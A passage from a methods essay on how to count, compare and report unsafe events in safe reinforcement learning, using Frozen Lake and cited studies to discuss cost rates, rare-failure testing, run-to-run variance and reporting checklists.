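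Ray and colleagues called the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and named two weaknesses. First, averaging over a long run can hide a bad start. If the first 1,000 steps are unsafe, they make up 1% of a run of 100,000 steps but only 0.1% of a run of a million. Second, an agent whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as one whose cost is steady.

Later papers use the same formula under other names. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, call it "cost regret", and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, call it the "total cost rate". Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of unsafe steps in test episodes after training, which makes it possible to compare the two:

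| Task | Method | Unsafe steps in tests | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Recovery RL | 0.10% | 16.63% |
| Balancing a pole | Lagrangian | 0.03% | 9.05% |
| Balancing a pole | USL, their own method | 0.00% | 1.77% |
| Running with a speed limit | Lagrangian | 27.17% | 8.01% |
| Running with a speed limit | TD3, which ignores cost | 95.34% | 62.56% |

In the pole task, where the unsafe event was turning too fast, all three methods looked almost perfect in tests, but during training Recovery RL had about nine times as many unsafe steps as USL. In the running task, the final policies of TD3 and the Lagrangian method were less safe than their training average. An agent may become more dangerous as it gets better at the task, because one that can barely walk can't exceed a speed limit.

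A single rate for the whole run can't show such a trend. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore also reports the percentage of training completed by the time 90% of the violations had occurred. Another option is a rolling rate, which covers only the most recent steps. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rolling rate showed short bursts of violations when the agent met unfamiliar conditions.

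An average since the start of training would smooth out such bursts. Suppose 1% of the first 90,000 steps were unsafe, and then half of the next 1,000 were. The average since the start rises only to about 1.5%, while the rate over the last 1,000 steps is 50%.

### How often and how far over the limit

Counting the episodes that go over the limit gives a breach of 1 the same weight as a breach of 100, so the size of the breach matters too. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) examined both how often and by how much each method exceeded its cost budget in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that adapt to a new task from their recent history without any change to their networks. Suppose one agent exceeds its budget in 18% of episodes, by 12 on average, and another exceeds it in 36%, by 6. Multiplying frequency by size gives an average excess of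 about 2.2 per episode for both, so that number alone doesn't show the difference between them.

The size of a breach can be ambiguous. The paper on ADRC Lagrangian methods defines it as the average excess over the episodes that broke the limit, but its results don't seem to follow this definition. For example, in a task where a simulated car drives in circles, TD3 with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty broke the limit in 53% of episodes, with a reported excess of 17.18 and an average cost of 38.06.

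The paper's other results imply a limit of 25. If 17.18 were the average excess in the episodes that broke the limit, the average cost could be at most 25 + 0.53 × 17.18, or about 34.1. The number is more likely an average over all episodes, including those with no excess. If so, the episodes that broke the limit exceeded it by about 32 on average, nearly twice the figure in the table.

The average overshoot that Tomilin and colleagues measured also counts only cost above the limit.

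### Ten brief entries or two long stays

Here are two invented training logs, each with 100 episodes of 100 steps. In log A, the agent enters a hazard in ten different episodes and leaves after one step each time. In log B, it enters a hazard in two episodes but stays for five steps each time.

| Measure | Log A | Log B | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe entries | 10 | 2 | B |
| Share of episodes with an unsafe event | 10% | 2% | B |
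| Cost rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | Neither |
| Cost per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| Episodes over a limit of 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Longest run of unsafe steps | 1 | 5 | A |

B is safer by number of entries, A is safer by longest run, and their cost rates are the same. The right measure depends on how the harm happens. If a robot breaks a vase as soon as it touches one, B is safer because it made contact only twice. If the hazard is a hot surface that the robot can cross quickly but not stand on, A is safer.

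A measure from 2024, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), addresses the second kind of harm. It estimates the expected length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode. The argument for it is that the final policy's cost and the average cost over training don't show how unsafe steps are distributed. An occasional unsafe step may mean that the agent noticed the danger and left, while a long run means that it didn't or couldn't.

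Averaging the longest run over all episodes can hide differences in how long the runs are. In log A, ten of the 100 episodes have a longest run of 1 and the others have none, so the average is 0.1. Log B has the same average because two of its 100 episodes have a longest run of 5. Only an average over the worst episodes, or over those with at least one unsafe step, would separate the logs. The longest run also doesn't show how many runs an episode has, since an episode with one run of five steps scores the same as an episode with six such runs.

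### Success and opportunity

None of the measures so far would penalise the Frozen Lake agent that always chooses Up and never reaches the goal. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, count the training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without exceeding its cost budget, so the Frozen Lake agent would score zero. They used this measure on a grid where the length of each step varied at random and each step inside a marked area cost 1.

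The budget was 5, so a "safe" episode could include five unsafe steps. Girstl and colleagues value the count of safe episodes partly because extreme episodes can't distort it. For safety this is also a drawback, because an episode with a cost of 6 lowers the count as much as one with a cost of 600.

Speed also affects the count, because every agent trained for 500,000 steps, however many episodes that took. An agent that always succeeds safely in 50 steps would reach a count of 10,000, while an equally reliable agent that takes 100 steps would reach only 5,000. Dividing the count by the number of episodes removes this effect. Girstl and colleagues also report this share, which they call the safe goal rate.

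Another approach is to count how often the agent had the opportunity to fail. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, used it to test trained robot policies in simulated kitchens and on tabletops. Each safety rule applies only after a certain event. For example, the rule that a robot must hold an object steadily applies once it has grasped one. They calculate

violations per opportunity = V / N

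unsafe steps per opportunity = U / N

where N is the number of times the rule applied, V is the number of times the robot broke it, and U is the number of steps the robot spent breaking it.

Suppose one robot grasps 200 objects and drops 10, while another often stalls, grasps only 20 and drops 4. The second robot drops fewer objects, but its drop rate is 20%, compared with 5% for the first. However, dividing by the number of risky situations hides how often an agent enters them. An agent that enters fewer can still be the better choice, so one that stays away from the edge of a hole deserves some credit for doing so.

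### Calculating the final risk exactly

If the true transition probabilities are known, nobody has to run the final policy to find out how often it fails. Let f(s) be the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state from s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

f(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ P(s, a, s′) f(s′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a. The outer sum is over actions and the inner one over next states. If there are several solutions, the smallest is correct. This differs from β, the lowest possible risk, because the agent follows its actual policy rather than the safest one. The 3/17 chance of falling on the standard Frozen Lake is a result of this kind, and so were the unsafe percentages for the learned shields in crossroads and gravity.

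An exact probability has no sampling error, but it is only as accurate as the model. It should also be stated with a time limit, since the 3/17 (about 18%) drops to about 16% if episodes end after 100 steps.

The paper on kernel-based safe exploration gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of staying safe. If that bound is 0.90, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1, so a method with a smaller bound isn't necessarily less safe.

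### Counting rules that change the result

The number of unsafe events depends on whether an unsafe event ends the episode. In Frozen Lake, a fall ends the episode, so each episode has at most one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of touching a hazard on each step, and episodes last up to 100 steps. Over 1,000 episodes, it touches a hazard about 634 times if the first contact ends the episode, and about 1,000 times if it doesn't. The rate per step is 1% in both cases, because episodes that end early have fewer steps.

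The number of violations can depend heavily on whether unsafe behaviour ends the episode. *CAPSULE* (2026) tests safe learning methods on simulated walking and running robots. Unsafe behaviour often ends the episode early for the robot called Walker, but HalfCheetah carries on after toppling over or going too fast. According to the paper, this is why all the methods had many more violations with HalfCheetah. The difference in violations is therefore weak evidence about which task is harder to learn safely.

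Safety Gym adds a cost of 1 for every step the robot spends in a hazard, so the total depends on how often the robot chooses an action. A one-second stay adds 50 if the robot chooses 50 actions a second, but 10 if it chooses 10. With a limit of 25, only the robot that chooses more often exceeds it, although both did the same thing. The number of entries into hazards and the share of unsafe steps don't depend on how often the robot chooses.

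Counting entries requires a rule for when each stay in a hazard ends. Otherwise, a robot weaving along the hazard's edge could be counted as entering dozens of times in seconds. Huang and colleagues give each safety rule a recovery condition. After recording a violation, their program waits until the robot meets this condition before checking again. Without this reset, the program could record only the first violation in an episode.

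When one step breaks several rules, Safety Gym can either add up their costs or record a single cost of 1 for the step. Its benchmark tasks record the single cost. Ascari and colleagues keep a running total of broken safety rules, so a step that broke two rules could add two to the total.

A near miss, in which a shield blocks a dangerous action, is not an unsafe event, and counting it as one would penalise the shield for working. Blocked actions are still worth counting separately because their number shows how much the agent relies on the shield. In the partial-observability experiments described earlier, the shielded agents had no violations during training, but those whose shield was then suddenly switched off had hundreds. A count of blocked actions might have given warning of this.

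Slips create another kind of near miss. An agent that chooses Down on square 4 of the standard lake avoids falling two times in three. Those choices were just as risky as the ones that ended in a fall, but a count of falls leaves them out. Adding up the chance of falling on each move would include them and be less affected by luck, but it requires knowing the slip probabilities.

Ray and colleagues recommend counting unsafe events across everything the agent did during training, rather than only in separate test episodes. CAPSULE instead counts violations in ten evaluation episodes after each training update. These counts show how safe the policy was at each stage but leave out what happened while the agent was collecting its training data.

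Counts that leave out data collection and pretraining can miss even more unsafe events. Sampling each of Frozen Lake's 44 pairs of square and action 1,000 times, as in the earlier example, causes about 9,000 falls before the shield exists. If the shielded agent then falls 50 times, a paper could correctly report either 50 falls or about 9,050, depending on whether it includes data collection. In a simulator, the first 9,000 falls use only computing time, so a paper should give the two numbers separately and state where each set of falls took place. The same applies to practice runs, tuning runs and accidents in borrowed data.

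## How should a count of unsafe events be read?

Whether 1,800 falls on Frozen Lake is a good or bad result depends on how many episodes the agent played, how slippery the ice was and how often the agent reached the goal.

### Turn the count into a rate

An agent with 60 falls in 100,000 steps has a lower rate than one with 40 falls in 50,000 steps: 0.6 per 1,000 steps, against 0.8. The choice between steps and episodes matters too. Compare an agent that moves at random on the standard ice with the policy most likely to reach the goal, again without a time limit:

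| | Random moves | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per episode | 7.7 | 49 |
| Falls per 1,000 episodes | 986 | 176 |
| Falls per 1,000 steps | 129 | 3.6 |

The random agent falls 5.6 times as often per episode but about 35 times as often per step. A rate per step suits a machine that runs all day, and a rate per episode suits one that makes a fixed number of trips.

Agents that train for the same number of episodes may have had very different numbers of chances to do something unsafe, because episodes vary in length. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode while another finds the goal in 100. The first agent then seems to learn in fewer episodes, although it has had 100 times as much experience and 100 times as many chances to fall.

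### Compare it with the unavoidable risk

The best policy on the standard ice falls in 3/17 of episodes, so in 10,000 independent episodes it falls about 1,765 times on average. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 3/17 × 14/17) ≈ 38

A count of 1,800 unsafe events is less than one standard deviation above the best policy's average, and that policy would do at least that badly about 18% of the time. A count of 1,900 is 3.5 standard deviations above the average. The best policy would produce a count that high about once in 5,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation.

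A count of falls should be compared with the best policy's count on the same task. On the milder ice, where three moves in four succeed, the best policy falls only about 67 times in 10,000 episodes, so 1,800 falls would be a very poor result. On the standard ice, with the usual limit of 100 steps, the best policy falls about 1,600 times.

This calculation works for a fixed policy. During training, episodes aren't independent, because each fall changes the agent's value table and therefore its later choices. Suppose half of all training runs settle early on a route with an 18% chance of falling, and the other half on one with a 30% chance. Over 10,000 episodes, each run then has roughly 1,800 or 3,000 falls. Runs differ from their average of 2,400 by about 600, while the formula for independent episodes gives a standard deviation of 43.

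The number of unavoidable falls is still useful for interpreting falls during training. An agent that fell 2,500 times in 10,000 training episodes had about 735 more falls than the best policy would have had, and a better learning method could have prevented only those extra falls.

### What zero falls can show

Suppose a finished policy gets through n independent episodes without falling. If its true chance of falling is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

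(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 episodes without a fall, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30 falls in the next 10,000 episodes. Statisticians get this limit by dividing three by the number of episodes, and call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the same rule for reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

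With fewer trials, solving the equation exactly is better. Some researchers use 0.025 instead of 0.05, which gives a more cautious limit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, uses 0.025 for a result of no successes in eight training runs. The true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/8), or about 37%.

A tester can also use the rule to work out how many episodes to run. Showing at 95% confidence that an agent falls less than once in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes if the agent never falls, or about 47,000 if it falls once.

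### Searching for rare failures

The number of episodes such tests need quickly becomes impractical. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. Their median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, and the agent had trained for fewer than 300,000. When they tested 50 versions of an agent on random episodes, 36 never failed, so the test couldn't rank those 36.

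They therefore searched for failures deliberately. They trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting positions were dangerous. By testing those positions first, they found a failure after a median of 33 episodes.

Testing dangerous starts too often exaggerates the failure rate, but importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure from those starts a smaller weight. Suppose 1% of starts are dangerous, the agent fails on one in 1,000 of those, and it never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. If half of 10,000 tests use dangerous starts, the agent fails about five times, whereas 10,000 ordinary tests would probably find no failures. Dangerous starts are 50 times as common in these tests as they are naturally, so each failure counts as 1/50. The estimated failure rate is therefore (5 × 1/50)/10,000, or one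 in 100,000.

With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. But the method relies on weaker versions of the agent failing in similar ways to the final one. If the network misses some kind of dangerous starting state, the estimate will often be too low.

Researchers still use this approach. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a Go2 robot has a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000. Random testing would take about 2,800 episodes to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100. A tester might want 100 because a count of k independent rare events is typically off by about √k, so a count of 100 is off by about 10, or 10%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*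 (2026) uses importance sampling to certify an upper limit on a control system's failure probability. It always draws some tests from the ordinary distribution, which limits the weight of any single failure. If 20% of the tests are ordinary, for example, no weight can exceed 5.

Every Frozen Lake episode begins on the same square, so a simulator can't choose more dangerous starts. It could instead make dangerous slips more common and correct for this by multiplying together one factor per move. Over a 49-step episode, these products can vary so much that the estimate becomes very noisy. If the slip probabilities are known, it is easier to calculate the risk exactly.

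### Twelve events against twenty

Suppose two methods train for equally many steps, and the first has 12 unsafe events and the second has 20. If the methods were equally dangerous, each of the 32 events would be equally likely to come from either, like a coin toss. In 32 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 20 happens about 21% of the time, which is the two-sided p-value. The first method's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3 times the second's. This result doesn't establish that one method is safer or that the two are equally safe.

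With 32 events, the split would have to be at least as uneven as 9 to 23 to bring p below 0.05. With more events in the same ratio as 12 to 20, such as 60 to 100, p would be about 0.002. Unequal exposure also changes p. If the method with 12 events had trained for twice as many steps as the other, it would be expected to have two-thirds of the events if their event rates were equal, and p would be about 0.001.

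All of these p-values assume that events happen independently of each other, which is rarely true in training.

### Why the training run is the unit

Events cluster within a training run because a run that learns a bad habit keeps repeating it. Here are two ways in which five runs of each method could produce the same totals of 12 and 20:

| | Events in each run of method A | Events in each run of method B | p |
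|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.008 |
| One bad run | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 18 | 1 |

These p-values come from a permutation test. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) also uses permutation tests to compare algorithms. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. In the even case, only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference in totals as large as 8, so p = 2/252. In the other case, the group containing the run with 18 events always has a total of at least 20, so every division gives a difference of at least 8 and p = 1.

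Method B's bad run may still be the most important result in the table, since a buyer who will train only one robot needs to know that a run can go that badly. Four of method B's five runs were safer than any run of method A and the fifth was far worse, so the mean of 4 events per run doesn't describe any of them.

Some popular statistics exclude such runs by design. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that papers typically report three to ten runs and often ignore the uncertainty in their averages. They recommend confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the best 25% and the worst 25% of runs before averaging. This makes comparisons of reward across many tasks much more stable. But if we apply the interquartile mean to the table, rounding down to drop one run at each end, method B's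 average falls from 4 to 0.67, and B looks safer than A, whose average is 2.33.

Patterson and colleagues make this objection with real agents. They trained many deep Q-networks on simple tasks and found rare catastrophic runs on nearly every task. In a cliff task, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode, and others stayed in a corner forever. *ACReL* (2021) shows a similar mixture in its run-by-run results for risk-sensitive agents near lava, with ten seeds per method. Most policies went around the lava, but some waited at a wall and some went straight into the lava.

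A small number of runs can easily miss such behaviour. In another of Patterson and colleagues' tasks, about 5% of runs went badly wrong. At that rate, ten runs would all look fine with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one, which is the rule of three again, applied to runs instead of episodes. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the average of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. With five runs, this is just the worst run, which is still a poor guide to what could happen in the next hundred.

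### How many runs are enough?

A confidence interval shows how precisely we know the mean, so it narrows as runs are added, but adding runs doesn't reduce how much they vary. Patterson and colleagues recommend showing this spread with a tolerance interval, which is wide enough to contain, say, 90% of all possible runs with 95% confidence.

Three runs can also give similar results by luck. Tomilin and colleagues repeated their easiest tasks with 20 seeds, the numbers that start each run's random choices. Averaged over tasks, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to be similar.

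Researchers disagree about how many runs a reliable interval needs. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the runs, worked well with ten runs when they pooled results from 26 Atari games. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested a different way of combining scores and concluded that researchers need at least 100 runs per algorithm and task to trust such intervals. When measuring safety on a single task, there are no results from other tasks to pool, so the minimum of 100 seems the better guide.

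More test episodes can't replace more training runs. Suppose R runs each produce a final policy, and we test each policy for E episodes. If the policies' true fall rates have a standard deviation of σ and average p, the typical error of the overall rate is about

√( σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(R·E) )

If p = 20% and σ = 6 percentage points, five runs with 100 tests each give an error of 3.2 points. Raising the tests to 10,000 per run reduces the error only to 2.7 points, while using 20 runs with 100 tests each reduces it to 1.6 points.

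In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) separated these sources of error in 60 runs on a small grid task where the agent had to pick up a ball. About ten seeds per method were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success. A yes-or-no verdict on whether each run had learned the task required about 100, because 76% of the variation in that verdict between runs was evaluation noise. Labelling a policy "safe" because its average cost is below 25 could discard information in the same way.

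Giving both methods the same seeds makes a comparison more precise if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other (*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, 2025). If the correlation is 0.5 and both methods vary equally, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them. On slippery ice the benefit may be small, because once two agents take different paths, the same random numbers cause slips in different places.

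### Check that the agent did the task

The agents that waited at a wall near the lava had no unsafe events, and neither did those that stayed in a corner of the cliff task. These agents would rank first if we counted only unsafe events.

On the standard lake without a time limit, we can correct for this, because no policy can have fewer than three falls for every fourteen successes on average. These three invented agents each played 10,000 episodes:

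| Agent | Successes | Falls | Fewest expected falls for that many successes | Extra falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses half the time | 4,200 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Crosses badly | 2,000 | 900 | 429 | 471 |

The last two agents fall the same number of times, but the third could have avoided about half of its falls without giving up any successes. The first has no extra falls but is useless. Reporting falls and successes together shows both facts, while a single combined score can hide either one.

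Most tasks have no known formula for the unavoidable risk. A researcher can still plot unsafe events against successes for several settings of each method. A method is clearly better only if it has fewer unsafe events at the same level of success.

### Look at when the events happened

Suppose two agents each fall 200 times in 10,000 training episodes. The first agent's falls all happen in the first 1,000 episodes, while the second falls about 20 times in every 1,000 throughout. If nothing changes, the second will fall about 200 times in the next 10,000 episodes. The first may not fall at all, though by the rule of three, about three falls would still be consistent with its last 9,000 episodes, which had none.

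Early falls happen mostly because the agent is still learning. They matter greatly on a real machine but hardly at all in a simulator. If the agent still falls at a steady rate late in training, the falls may be unavoidable, as on the standard lake, where an agent keeps falling even with the best policy. They may also come from random exploration, in which case the rate should drop when exploration is switched off. If neither explains the rate, the agent has settled on a bad policy.

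Chan and colleagues recommend dividing training into a beginning, a middle and an end and reporting each separately. They also measure drawdown, how far performance has dropped from its best level so far. Applied to safety, drawdown would show when an agent forgets what it learned from earlier accidents. If the agent's fall rate declines to 18% and later rises to 30%, its drawdown is 12 percentage points, even if its average over the whole run looks acceptable.

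### Ask what each method knew

An oracle shield is given the true slip probabilities, so it should outperform a learner that has to discover them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats its oracle as a benchmark rather than a competing method.

An unnoticed difference in information can also make one method look better than another. In Reveron-Fonseca's task, a network with memory beat one without by 25 percentage points, but it could also use its memory to count steps, and episodes ended after 32. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the same size the step number, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory on new maps. A safe learning method that has a map of the hazards, a hand-written escape policy or an expert needs the same kind of check. Researchers should give its rival that information too and measure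 how much of the advantage remains. If this isn't possible, they should at least count the unsafe events that gathering the information caused.

Tuning can also make a count misleadingly low, and readers can't tell from the count alone. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings, each with an expected count of 16 unsafe events. The lowest of the 20 counts will be about 9 on average, just by chance. A fair comparison gives every method the same tuning budget, then reruns the chosen settings with new seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found a related problem in Atari results, where some papers reported the best score reached during training instead of the final one. This difference in scoring was larger than the differences between the algorithms.

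### What a paper should report

- What counts as one unsafe event, and whether it ends the episode.
- The number of steps, episodes, successes and unsafe events in every run, including the runs that failed.
- The slip probabilities, the time limit and, if anyone can calculate it, the unavoidable risk.
- An interval for the mean based on variation between runs, together with the worst run.
- An upper limit wherever the count is zero.
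- Separate counts for the beginning, middle and end of training, and for the final policy with exploration off.
- Everything each method knew in advance, and the unsafe events that data collection, practice and tuning caused.
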